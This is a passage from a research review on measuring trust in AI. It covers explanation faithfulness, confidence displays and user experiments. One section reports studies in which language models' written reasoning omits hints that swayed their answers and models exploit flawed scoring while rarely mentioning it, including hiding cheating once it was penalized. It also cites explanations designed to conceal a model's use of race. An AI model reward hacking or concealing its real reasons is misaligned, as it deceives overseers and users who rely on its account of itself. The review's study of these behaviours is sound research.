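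Words in a text break the assumption because each one depends on those before it. Ulmer adapted the method by giving the most weight to past cases similar to the current one, and tested it on German-to-English translation and open-ended text generation. The sets of possible next words were smaller than with other methods and more often contained the next word in the reference text. However, a set can contain that word even when the sentence it belongs to is false.

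### Removing words to test an explanation

An accurate model can still be right for bad reasons. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of the test posts correctly. LIME's explanations showed that it relied heavily on words such as "Posting" in the headers, which had nothing to do with religion but were common in one group.

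This explanation is faithful if the classifier used "Posting", though most people would find it a strange reason. An explanation that pointed to "God" and "belief" would have seemed sensible but been wrong about this classifier. Researchers use "faithfulness" for how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computed, and "plausibility" for how convincing people find it. Confusing the two is dangerous because a plausible explanation can hide a fault that the user needs to know about.

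People have to judge plausibility, but researchers can test faithfulness without them. The most common test is to remove the words that the explanation marks as important. ERASER, the benchmark that Jacovi and Miller examined, uses two scores. Comprehensiveness is how much the model's confidence in its answer falls when the marked words are removed. Sufficiency is how much it falls when only the marked words are left. Suppose a model is 90% confident that a film review is positive, 55% confident without the marked words, and 85% confident with only the marked words. Comprehensiveness is then 0.35 and sufficiency is 0.05. These are good results, because a faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency.

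A review with words deleted is unlike the model's training data, so the model's confidence may fall because the text is odd and not because those words mattered. Sara Hooker and colleagues tried to solve this in 2019 by removing the supposedly important parts of pictures and retraining the model on what was left. If the removed parts mattered, the retrained model should perform much worse. For many popular methods of identifying important parts, it performed no worse than after random parts were removed. However, the retrained model may have learned to use clues that the original did not use.

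In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues used a simpler check on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly influenced a model. They replaced the model's learned settings with random numbers, erasing everything it had learned, and made the maps again. Some methods produced almost the same maps, so those maps mostly traced the edges of objects in the picture. Grad-CAM, which Mamun and colleagues list among the approaches to trustworthiness in medical imaging, passed the test. Passing shows that the map depends on the model but doesn't show that the map is right.

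Jacovi and Miller's causal test of trust asks whether a user's trust changes when the model gets worse. Adebayo and colleagues similarly asked whether the explanation changes. A user whose trust is based on a saliency map that never changes cannot pass Jacovi and Miller's test.

### Do models write down their real reasons?

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning looks like a record of how the model reached its answer, and it is often very plausible. To test whether it is faithful, researchers plant a hint in the question and check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

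In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. In the examples at the start of each prompt, they rearranged the options so that the right answer was always A. The models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, then tended to choose A for the new question too, but gave other reasons for choosing it. In another version, the prompt included a remark that the user thought a particular answer was right, and accuracy fell by up to 36 percentage points on a set of 13 tasks. Of 426 explanations that supported a biased answer, only one mentioned the bias.

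In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the same idea to models trained to reason at length. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. They kept the cases where the hint changed the model's answer to the hinted one, and allowed for answers that would have changed by chance. The hint evidently affected these answers, so a faithful account of the reasoning should mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

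In another experiment, they trained models in settings where a flaw in the scoring rewarded wrong answers. The models exploited the flaw in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

Iván Arcuschin and colleagues looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting anything in the prompts in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025). They asked models pairs of questions, such as whether one river is longer than another and whether the second is longer than the first. Some models answered yes to both, with a sensible-looking argument each time. For at least one of the two questions, the model must have built its argument around an answer it had reached for another reason. They found such patterns in 13% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning switched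 on.

The same model looks very unfaithful in one test and almost perfectly faithful in another because the tests count different cases. Chen and colleagues counted only cases where they knew that a hint had influenced the answer, and measured how often the model mentioned it. Arcuschin and colleagues counted all pairs of questions, including the great majority in which the model had no reason to contradict itself. A low rate of contradiction in the second test is reassuring about ordinary comparisons, but it is little evidence of what the model would do with a hint from a professor.

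A model can also easily use a hint such as "the answer is A" without mentioning it, because copying the answer takes no reasoning. METR, an organization that tests AI models, reported in August 2025 that when models had to work through several steps to use a hint, their written reasoning almost always revealed it. This suggests that written reasoning is more reliable when a model needs it to solve the problem. It would therefore be more useful for catching a complicated plan than a simple bias, such as a preference for option A.

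Tamera Lanham and colleagues had measured this dependence more directly in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They cut the reasoning short or inserted a mistake, then checked whether the final answer changed. It often didn't, though results varied widely by task. On most tasks, larger models depended on their written reasoning less than smaller ones. If the answer stays the same, the model didn't need the written reasoning, but that reasoning may still fairly describe why the answer is right.

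A good score on any of these tests may become less reliable as evidence if developers start training models to achieve it. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that when they penalized a model for mentioning cheating in its reasoning, it sometimes kept cheating without mentioning it.

### The user whom the tests leave out

Together, these tests can show how often a model is right, whether it is more confident in good answers than in bad ones, and whether its explanations depend on what it computed. They allow fair comparisons and are easier to repeat than any study of users, because two laboratories can run the same questions on the same model and get nearly the same result.

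A model can do well on these tests and still not help the people who use it. The satellite receiver on the *Royal Majesty* correctly flagged its data as invalid, but neither the autopilot nor the officers acted on the flag. Similarly, an assistant may calculate well-calibrated probabilities, but its interface may never display them, or the user may read 70% as a passing grade.

Coscia and colleagues cite work by Xu and colleagues showing that measured and perceived trustworthiness can diverge, so users may not act on a good benchmark score. They add that a benchmark's average is more useful for comparing models than for inspecting a single response. For a digital textbook, they therefore worked with education specialists to develop 20 measures that apply to individual responses, and marked the passages that caused concern. The specialists agreed more often about which of two responses was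 better when they could see these measures. They may have judged the responses better, or they may all have followed the same numbers. Deciding between these explanations would require testing which responses helped students learn.

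## Experiments that measure the system and its users together

To learn whether a better test score helps anyone, researchers need to change or measure some property of a system and record how people respond on the same task. This was easy in the milk plant because the researchers programmed the faults themselves. Experiments with AI have varied a model's accuracy, the confidence it displays and the explanations that come with its answers. These changes often made people more or less willing to accept the AI's output, but there is much less evidence that they improved people's decisions.

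### Early results on accuracy, confidence and explanations

Ming Yin, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Hanna Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, told people how accurate a model was and then let them observe its accuracy. Both the stated and the observed accuracy affected trust, and the effect of the stated accuracy depended on the observed accuracy. According to Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, a 2022 study by Rechkemmer and Yin also tested the model's confidence in each prediction, which affected trust much less than either kind of accuracy.

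This is awkward for anyone who hopes that displaying confidence will help users decide case by case, since overall accuracy can't do that.

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2020), Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy found that showing people the model's confidence improved their trust calibration but did not make their decisions more accurate. Explaining individual predictions had no noticeable effect on trust calibration. According to Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati's *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), decisions did not improve because people could not tell right predictions from wrong ones at the same level of confidence.

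For example, suppose a model gives 100 predictions with 70% confidence and 70 of them are right. A user who would be right on only 60 of these cases does best to follow the model every time, unless she can recognize some of its 30 mistakes. The confidence figure can't help her recognize them, because it is 70% for every prediction. A low figure is also little help if she has no better answer of her own. To improve on the model, she needs information that it lacks. This was also a factor in Zhang and colleagues' results.

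Explanations can also mislead people into trusting a model more, as Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani showed in *"How Do I Fool You?"* (2020). Their explanations reproduced the model's decisions well but hid how it made them, including its use of features that people would have objected to, such as race.

### What a language model knows and what people think it knows

Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared a language model's confidence in its answers with readers' confidence in those answers. They called the difference the calibration gap. They also compared how well each measure of confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, and called that difference the discrimination gap.

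People who read the model's usual explanations overestimated its accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. The researchers then adjusted the explanations to express doubt when the model's confidence was low, and both gaps narrowed.

In this experiment, people judged the answers more accurately because they had information that the model's usual wording did not convey. But the result is only about their beliefs. A person who correctly thinks an answer has a 60% chance of being right must still decide whether to use it, look it up or ask someone else.

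### Better probabilities and the same behaviour

Nizri and colleagues tested whether better confidence calibration changes what people do. They trained one neural network to forecast rain in Australia and another to predict whether borrowers would repay their loans. They corrected the networks' probabilities with isotonic regression, which uses past cases to learn how often events with a given stated probability happen. Expected calibration error fell from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans, while accuracy stayed at about 80%.

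In the rain experiment, 150 people each saw 20 forecasts. After each one, they rated from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity, learned whether it had rained, and rated their trust in the system. In the loan experiment, 175 people acted as loan officers. For each of 20 loans, they rated how likely they were to approve it, saw the system's prediction, and could then change their rating. Nizri and colleagues used the correlation between the system's predictions and people's ratings to measure how closely people followed the system.

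Confidence calibration alone made almost no difference to either the correlation or stated trust. Nizri and colleagues had expected that people would also need help with reading the probabilities. According to prospect theory, developed by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people treat a stated probability p as if it were

$$w(p)=\frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma}+(1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

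With γ at 0.71, a value fitted to survey answers from the United States, a stated 90% feels like 79% and a stated 10% feels like 17%. The researchers therefore made the displayed probabilities more extreme. Where the calibrated model gave an 80% chance of rain, their formula would display 94%, and where it gave 20%, the formula would display 13%. (The formula is an approximation. To make a probability feel like exactly 80%, the display should read 91%.)

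In both experiments, people's ratings followed these adjusted predictions more closely than the ones that were only calibrated. Stated trust still did not change. It was lower only in a group that saw similar probabilities paired with random outcomes, so people noticed when the forecasts were worthless.

These results are weaker evidence against confidence calibration than they seem, because calibration may barely affect a correlation. If every forecast overstates the chance of rain by ten percentage points, and people cancel a few more picnics as a result, the correlation stays the same. Isotonic regression also never reverses the order of a model's predictions, so someone who notices only whether a figure is high or low has nothing new to react to. An average correction of about nine percentage points may also be too small to change an answer on a five-point scale.

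The benefit of the adjustment is also uncertain. More extreme figures can produce a higher correlation simply because they spread people's ratings out more, which makes random variation in the ratings matter less. The results from the group with random outcomes don't rule this out, since those people had good reason to ignore the figures.

A closer match between predictions and ratings does not necessarily mean better decisions. The loan officers earned or lost up to 10 cents per loan, depending on whether the borrower repaid, and their average bonus was $0.31 out of a possible $2. Comparing the groups' bonuses would have shown whose decisions were better, but Nizri and colleagues do not make that comparison.

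The adjustment also makes the displayed figure badly calibrated. For example, it might rain on only 80% of the days when the screen shows 94%. Nizri and colleagues cite a similar finding by Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022), in which people made more accurate decisions with an AI that overstated its confidence. These results suggest that the best-calibrated number isn't always the most useful one to display. But regular users might eventually learn that 94% means 80%, and then the adjustment would overcorrect.

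### Explanations that people find helpful

Palod and colleagues studied explanations of answers that people could not check. They gave 125 high school graduates eight difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with answers from the language model DeepSeek R1. They chose the problems so that four answers were right and four were wrong. Participants earned 25 cents for each answer they correctly judged as right or wrong.

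One group of 25 saw only the answers. The other groups also saw the model's full written reasoning, a summary of it, an argument for the answer, or arguments both for and against it.

| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference (points) | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 47.3% |
| Summary of reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 43.6% |
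| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 41.9% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues call the last column false trust. In their figures, it was highest among people who saw no explanation, although they write that reasoning and one-sided arguments increased it. They also describe the full reasoning as persuasive but not informative. Yet people who saw it accepted 15 points more of the right answers and no more of the wrong ones, so they could tell the two apart about as well as people who saw arguments for and against.

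People accepted more wrong answers only when they saw the one-sided argument, and that increase of 3.8 percentage points could easily be chance. Each group made about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the standard error of a difference between two groups is about 7 points. The decrease with two-sided arguments could also be chance.

The helpfulness ratings are more worrying. After each problem, people said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes 83% of the time for one-sided arguments and 57% for the full reasoning. But a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the one-sided arguments after the AI had answered, so people gave the highest ratings to text that had no direct connection with how the AI reached its answers. When they found the full reasoning helpful, they judged 87% of the answers to be right, but only 56% of their judgements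 were correct, compared with 67% when they found it unhelpful.

A 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues, cited by Palod and colleagues, also suggests that people have trouble recognizing faithful explanations. People who saw one response at a time trusted responses with unfaithful explanations as much as those with faithful ones. A developer could therefore make explanations more faithful without users noticing.

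Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, tested whether well-written explanations help with decisions, using GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 in place of human readers. The models made 2,730 judgements about forecasts of a French household's weekly electricity use. The same two models had written the explanations, which were short narratives of what had influenced each forecast. In an earlier study, narratives of this kind had scored between 4.0 and 4.8 out of 5 for qualities such as plausibility and coherence.

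The narratives didn't significantly improve accuracy on any of the five tasks. In one task, the models estimated the size of a forecast's error. They were right 45.0% of the time without a narrative, 47.9% with the correct one, and 45.8% with one written for a different week. Average confidence was 3.81 out of 5 without a narrative, 3.95 with the correct one, and 3.90 with the wrong one. Having any narrative at all may therefore have affected confidence more than its content did.

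In the most important task, the researchers corrupted the consumption figures for earlier weeks, which made the forecasts unreliable. The models identified 30% of these forecasts as unreliable without narratives, but only 15% with narratives. Narratives also raised the share of ordinary forecasts that the models correctly called reliable from 95.0% to 98.3%. The narratives made the models more likely to call both kinds of forecast reliable.

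These narratives accurately described what influenced the forecast, even when the forecast came from corrupted data. An explanation can therefore be faithful and still make a bad prediction look sensible. Lukassen and colleagues suggest showing a separate warning about unusual data before the narrative. They also think people may be even more susceptible to fluent text than language models are, but the experiment can't show this.

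### Where and how to show uncertainty

One answer from a language model can contain several claims, some more certain than others. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, compared ways of showing these differences in certainty to 192 people who had university degrees but did not work in medicine. Each person answered eight difficult medical questions with the help of prepared answers from GPT-4o mini, half right and half wrong. They could also follow links or search the web.

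A quarter of the participants saw no information about uncertainty. The others saw a single score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the argument, or shading on individual words.

| | None | Whole answer | Each step | Each word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
| Answered correctly | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |
| Confidence in own answer (out of 5) | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |

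Shading the words raised people's estimated rate of agreement with the AI from 83% to 89% when it was right and from 52% to 57% when it was wrong. Half of the AI's answers were wrong, so these changes nearly cancelled out, and the share of correct decisions did not improve.

Scores for each step had a different effect. People clicked on a link for 32% of questions, compared with 56% when they saw no uncertainty, and their web searches fell from 34% to 25%. They seem to have used the scores in place of outside evidence, although showing uncertainty was meant to encourage checking. Their agreement with the AI hardly changed, so recording only agreement would not have revealed the drop in checking.

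The level of detail may not have caused these differences. The word scores came from the model's token probabilities, while the other scores came from prompting the model to rate its confidence, and the displays also looked different. More importantly, Villavicencio and colleagues did not test whether any of the scores were accurate. If the words scored as uncertain were no more likely to be wrong than the others, no way of displaying the scores could have helped people find the mistakes.

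Villavicencio and colleagues describe an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" reduced people's reliance on wrong answers. An impersonal statement of uncertainty had less effect, though it gave almost the same information.

In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), Warren, Eser and colleagues tested chatbot displays on a much larger scale, with 5,151 American adults. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a medicine. The answer was either right or wrong, and it appeared alone or with an addition such as a confidence label, a percentage or sources. The researchers set the displayed confidence high or low independently of whether the answer was right.

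Participants rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers 3.77 out of 5 and that of low-confidence answers 3.62. They also rated right answers 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62. The confidence signal was arbitrary, but it affected their ratings about as much as whether the answer was right, and both effects were small. In the house plant example, the right and wrong answers differed on whether to water the plant sparingly or every day.

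Labels such as "high confidence" produced slightly more trust than percentages did. Once people learned whether the answer was right, correctness made a very large difference to trust, and the type of display no longer made a reliable one. On average, people who had seen high confidence then lost more trust than those who had seen low confidence. These results suggest that a chatbot cannot keep people's trust for long with a reassuring label if its answers are wrong. The displays could still be useful, because they are meant to help people who don't yet know the answer.

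Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight people, who disagreed about what the chatbot's confidence meant. Some thought it was the chance that the answer was right, others the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the source. One took high confidence to mean that the chatbot had already checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several changed their interpretation during the interview. Better calibration would not correct users' mistake if they read a confidence of 85% as a sign that the answer has already been checked.

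### Telling people about a model's limits

A developer could also describe a model's weaknesses before anyone uses it. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tried this with 418 people in the United Kingdom. Each person judged 15 predictions about whether a skin mark was melanoma, a type of skin cancer. The screen showed the model's score for melanoma, a score for how familiar the image was to the model, and a saliency map.

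Before starting, participants received one of five introductions. The most detailed showed that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could change the prediction a lot. After each prediction, participants rated from 0 to 100 their trust in it, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy. The 10% who best estimated the system's accuracy could earn an extra £1.50.

People who saw the weaknesses rated individual predictions differently from those who received the least information. But a 30-question trust scale at the end showed no reliable difference once the researchers allowed for how trusting people had been at the start. Ventura and colleagues did not record whether anyone relied on the predictions.

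Ventura and colleagues measured trust calibration as the distance between each person's ratings and the model's performance on the cases that person saw. People saw different sets of 15 cases, and the set explained about 31% of the variation in this distance. The introduction explained another 3%. The researchers concluded that people had noticed how well the model performed on their cases.

But this doesn't follow. Suppose everyone rates every prediction 70. If the model is right 70% of the time in one set of cases and 40% in another, the distance between rating and accuracy is 0 for people who saw the first set and 30 for those who saw the second. The set of cases explains all of the variation in distance, even though nobody noticed the difference in accuracy.

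The ratings themselves are better evidence. The set of cases explained 6.4% of the variation in them and the introduction another 5.4%, so experience with the cases may have mattered only slightly more than the introduction.

Trust calibration did not improve over the 15 cases. This is unsurprising because participants could compare the scores and maps with one another but never learned which marks were melanoma. In the rain experiment, people learned the outcome after every forecast, and operators in the milk plant learned it from the temperature of the milk.

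The three ratings were also almost interchangeable, with correlations from 0.87 to 0.93. These participants apparently did not distinguish trust from perceived trustworthiness, as researchers do, at least when they rated both with sliders on the same screen.

### When does a better system change what people do?

The experiments changed different things and measured different responses, so they don't provide a single estimate of how much a better system helps. They can still show which kinds of change had an effect:

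| Study | Change | Stated trust or confidence in the AI | Behaviour | Quality of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nizri and colleagues | Better confidence calibration | No clear change | No clear change | Not compared |
| Nizri and colleagues | More extreme probabilities | No clear change | Followed predictions more closely | Not compared |
| Villavicencio and colleagues | Uncertainty of each word | No clear change | Agreed more | No improvement |
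| Villavicencio and colleagues | Uncertainty of each step | No clear change | Checked less | No improvement |
| Warren and colleagues | High instead of low confidence | Small increase in perceived accuracy | Not measured | Not measured |
| Ventura and colleagues | Disclosing weaknesses | Small change in case ratings | Not measured | Not measured |

Behaviour changed most clearly when the researchers changed what people saw. The better probabilities in the first row made little difference, but exaggerated versions of them did. A developer could therefore reduce a model's calibration error without affecting its users, or change how users behave by displaying the probabilities differently, even if the model is no better.

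People did trust rain forecasts and loan predictions less when the predictions were unrelated to the outcomes. This suggests that users notice whether predictions distinguish between cases (resolution) more readily than whether the stated percentages are exactly right. But Nizri and colleagues only compared useful predictions with useless ones. Developers usually need to know whether a modest improvement would benefit users, and testing that requires several models whose resolution differs in steps.

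Stated trust was a poor guide to these changes in behaviour. It did not clearly change in the first four rows, although in three of them people changed how they followed, agreed with or checked the system. The last two experiments found small changes in ratings but did not record behaviour.

When a better system doesn't help its users, the remedy depends on where the process failed. Steyvers and colleagues found that the model's usual explanations did not convey its uncertainty, and that changing the wording helped. The people Warren interviewed could all see the confidence figure, but they needed to know what it meant. A more accurate figure would not help them, but a clearer label might.

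People may also see and understand a warning but have no reason to act on it, which would be a failure of incentive. In the rain experiment, nobody got wet or lost a deposit, so participants gained nothing by deciding carefully. In a real clinic, a doctor may know that a prediction is doubtful but have no time to check it. Warren and colleagues found that people trusted answers to high-stakes medical questions less than answers to everyday questions about house plants, but nobody had to act on any of the answers. None of the experiments in the table varied what participants stood to gain or lose on the same task, so they can't show how often incentives are the problem. Payment alone was not enough for Palod's participants, who earned money for correct judgements. Those who saw only the answers were still right just 54% of the time, because they couldn't solve the problems.

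There is therefore little evidence that better confidence calibration leads to better reliance. The clearest test found no effect, but its measure could barely have detected one. There is even less evidence for faithfulness, because none of these experiments compared explanations that differed only in faithfulness and counted people's correct decisions. The ratings from Sharma's and Palod's participants suggest that users left to themselves will not favor faithful explanations, though faithfulness may still help auditors who know what to look for.

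### What staged accuracy costs

Several of these researchers decided in advance how often the AI would be right, so that it would make enough mistakes for them to study how people respond. Villavicencio's 192 participants answered 1,536 questions in total, and the AI was wrong on half of them, or 768. If it had been right 95% of the time, it would have been wrong on only about 77.

But an AI that is wrong half the time can make the wrong design look best. In Palod's experiment, people who saw arguments for and against made slightly more correct judgements than people who saw only the argument for. Suppose people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the experiment, but 90% of the answers were right. The share of correct judgements would then be:

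| What people saw | AI right 50% of the time | AI right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 60% | 72% |
| Argument for | 58% | 71% |
| Arguments for and against | 60% | 66% |

With the more accurate AI, the one-sided argument does better than the two-sided one, because accepting right answers now matters more than rejecting wrong ones. Accepting every answer would do better still, at 90%. Guo and colleagues' decision theory implies that a designer who weighs the two kinds of mistake differently would get another ranking.

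But people would probably not accept answers at the same rates. Someone who has used an accurate assistant for months may accept its answers with little thought, while someone who notices several mistakes in eight questions may become suspicious. An experiment with a 50% accurate AI therefore can't reliably predict how people use a 90% accurate one, even after this kind of recalculation.

Staging the confidence figures as well creates a further problem. Real models are usually somewhat more likely to be right when their confidence is high, so it makes sense to take the figure into account. In Warren's experiment, answers were no more likely to be right when the figure was high. The experiment can therefore show that people react to the figure, but not whether reacting to a real one would help them. Nizri and colleagues avoided both problems by drawing cases at random from their test set.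 Ventura and colleagues used a real model too, but deliberately included some of its mistakes and some cases where the scores conflicted.

Researchers can control a system's accuracy but not how accurate people think it is. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, ran three experiments in which people gave feedback to a system. Although the system's true accuracy stayed the same in both tasks, participants thought it became less accurate over time when it identified objects in pictures and more accurate when it identified the topics of texts.

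In the picture task, correcting the outlines around objects also made people think the system was less accurate than if they had only said whether each result was right. Making the corrections may have drawn their attention to the system's mistakes. Participants in Palod's experiment likewise had to judge every answer, which few people do when they use a chatbot at home.

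## What counts of the literature show

In 2024, for the first time, researchers published more papers on trust in AI than on trust in automation. The count comes from *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* (2025), a *Bioengineering* review of thirty years of research. The review also proposes a framework for reporting system-side and human-side measures together.

| | Trust in AI | Trust in automation | AI's share |
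|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 264 | 214 | 55.2% |
| 2025, up to the last search in June | 206 | 111 | 65.0% |

At the same pace, the full-year totals for 2025 would be about 412 papers on AI and 222 on automation, so research on automation was holding steady while research on AI grew.

### How much of the shift is relabelling

AI's lead in 2024 was small. If the systems in 26 of the 264 AI papers had been called automation instead, automation would still have been ahead, by 240 to 238. The lead in 2025 is larger, and reversing it would take the same change in 48 of the 206 AI papers.

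Many systems could be called either automation or AI. Yin and colleagues' experiment on a model's accuracy and Zhang and colleagues' experiment on displayed confidence are among the ten most cited studies in *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (Benk, Kerstan and colleagues, 2024). Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) also include both experiments in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, because they count any system that can operate autonomously as automated. Both reviews also include self-driving cars.

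The methods section of the healthcare review lists four groups of search terms (trust, AI and explanation, human factors, and healthcare) but no rule for sorting the papers. A study needed at least one "AI-era element" to be included. If this rule also applied to the yearly counts, they leave out some automation papers and make AI's share look larger.

Benk and colleagues searched Google Scholar for the phrase "trust in AI" and got 157 results for all years up to 2017, 1,140 for 2018–2020 and 7,310 for 2021–2023. Some of that rise must come from changing fashion, with authors now writing "AI" where they would once have written "decision aid" or "expert system". Relabelling is unlikely to explain all of it, because the automation count should then have fallen as the AI count rose, and between 2024 and 2025 it apparently didn't.

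### Who studies trust in AI, and whom they cite

Benk and colleagues tried to keep automation out. They excluded automated machinery on the grounds that traditional automation does not learn, and searched five databases for experiments and surveys from 2000 to 2023 that measured people's trust in AI. Of 15,144 search results, they kept 1,156 papers. They accepted whatever the researchers called trust, including behaviour, but left out studies that claimed to measure only reliance. (Some automation got in anyway, such as a 2002 study of automated fault management.)

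Technical fields such as computer science and robotics produced 57.8% of the papers, while human factors, where the subject began, produced 3%. Researchers in the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom wrote more than half of the papers.

The works these papers cite are much older in outlook. Lee and See's 2004 review is the most cited, by 25.9% of the papers. It is followed by a 2011 meta-analysis on trust in robots by Peter Hancock and colleagues (16.4%), Mayer and colleagues' model of trust in organizations (14.5%) and Jian and colleagues' questionnaire (13.5%). Four of the ten most cited works appeared in the journal *Human Factors*.

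Benk and colleagues closely read 128 of the most cited papers on trust in AI and found that only six derived hypotheses about it from a theory of trust. Fifty-six applied no theoretical model of trust in AI, and another 23 used one of two models of technology acceptance, which predict whether people will adopt a product from factors such as how useful and easy to use they find it. Researchers often took a definition from Lee and See in the introduction and never returned to it.

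These figures describe prominent papers, not typical ones. Benk and colleagues took between five and ten papers from each discipline, so tourism, which has only eight papers, counts for at least half as much as computer science, which has 176. Ranking by citations also favours papers known for something other than their work on trust. Ribeiro and colleagues' paper on LIME has 9,120 citations, compared with 700 for the next study on the list, but it never defines trust. Most people who cite it are presumably interested in the explanation method.

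A review can also misreport a study. In Zhang's experiment, only the confidence figures improved trust calibration. Wischnewski and colleagues report this correctly, but Benk and colleagues write that the experiment indicated that explanations can improve calibration.

Growth slowed in 2022 and 2023, and Benk and colleagues wondered whether the field was stagnating. The later counts in the healthcare review suggest it was not, although they come from a different search.

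### How studies measure trust

Wischnewski and colleagues found more than 1,000 papers and kept 96, published from 1992 onwards, in which researchers compared people's trust with what the system could do. They excluded experiments that tested only whether an explanation raised trust. Only two medical papers remained, because in many of the others researchers had tried to increase trust in a system regardless of how good it was.

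Even among the 96, the usual test of trust calibration was weak. Researchers gave people systems of different reliability and checked whether they trusted the more reliable ones more. Like Jacovi and Miller's causal test, this cannot show whether people trust all the systems too much. Other researchers correlated trust with reliability, which has the same weakness.

A third group worked out the best behaviour and measured how far people departed from it. In an experiment by Jensen and colleagues, people looked for dangerous vehicles in images and could hand some of them to an automated aid. They earned credit for speed and accuracy, so the researchers could calculate how many images they ought to delegate. Delegating 18 counted as too much trust and delegating 10 as too little. This gives a definite standard for reliance, but not for trust. Wischnewski and colleagues found this kind of measure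 in 18 papers.

Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed 65 papers on appropriate trust from 2012 to mid-2022. About 40% measured trust by self-report, 26% by behaviour and 20% by both, while 14% proposed theories or frameworks without a user study. Of the user studies, 63% measured trust more than once. In Benk's sample of prominent papers, 88 of the 128 measured it only once. The difference probably comes from what the reviewers were looking for, since researchers who want to know whether trust becomes appropriate have more reason to measure it repeatedly.

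Most studies took place in safe, artificial settings. Wischnewski and colleagues counted 61 laboratory studies, 40 online studies and none in the field. In Mehrotra's review, only one study used a task that was itself risky, taking apart vehicle batteries for recycling. If trust requires vulnerability, this evidence is limited, because most of it comes from people who could lose only a few points or a small bonus.

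The results agree at least that people generally trust reliable systems more than unreliable ones. But in some of the experiments they trusted poor systems too much and good ones too little, which Lee and See would call poor resolution. They also reacted more strongly to signs of poor performance than to signs of good performance. In one experiment, people gave a lower rating to a system whose reliability had fallen from 100% to 80% than to one that had been 80% reliable all along.

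### Systems without users, and users without systems

Tests of explanations often involve no users. The healthcare review says that only about 5% of explainability studies include a human-centred evaluation, a figure it attributes to *Peeking Inside the Black-Box*, Adadi and Berrada's 2018 survey of explainable AI.

The figure is therefore older than most of the experiments on explanations in the previous sections, and it cannot show how common such evaluations are now. It also needs checking against the original survey, because some of the healthcare review's references are wrong. The review lists three works as reviews of trust in medical AI, but one is a meta-analysis of gene therapy. One of its sources on trust in aviation and nuclear power is a paper about employee retention.

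In Mehrotra's review, by contrast, 86% of the papers included a user study. But the review required some form of human involvement, so it was unlikely to include purely technical work. The two percentages describe different groups of papers, and neither gives the share for research on trustworthy AI as a whole.

*Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reviews papers from two AI ethics conferences, AIES and FAccT. The review screened 235 papers that contained the word "trustworthiness" and kept 43 that contributed to understanding the concept. Its table of measures lists nine papers that examined the system, for example by measuring its precision or the faithfulness of its explanations, and eight that used questionnaires or measured people's reliance. No paper appears in both groups.

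That is a striking but rough sign of a split. The table lists Liao and Sundar's paper under reliance behaviour, although it proposes a model and reports no experiment. A paper about users may also mention the AI's accuracy without counting as a study of the system.

In 34 of the 43 papers, the researchers described no attempt to verify or validate trustworthiness, that is, to show with objective evidence that a system has the properties in question. Five of the other nine relied on surveys, which measure only perceived trustworthiness.

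Researchers who study users do not all mean the same thing by trust either. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (Baltes, Speith and colleagues, 2025) found that software engineering researchers rarely define trust. In studies of coding assistants, they often equate it with the likelihood that a programmer accepts generated code. This measure is convenient because the companies that make these tools can record every suggestion a programmer accepts, rejects or changes. Some of the studies had co-authors at companies with a commercial interest in wider use of the tools.

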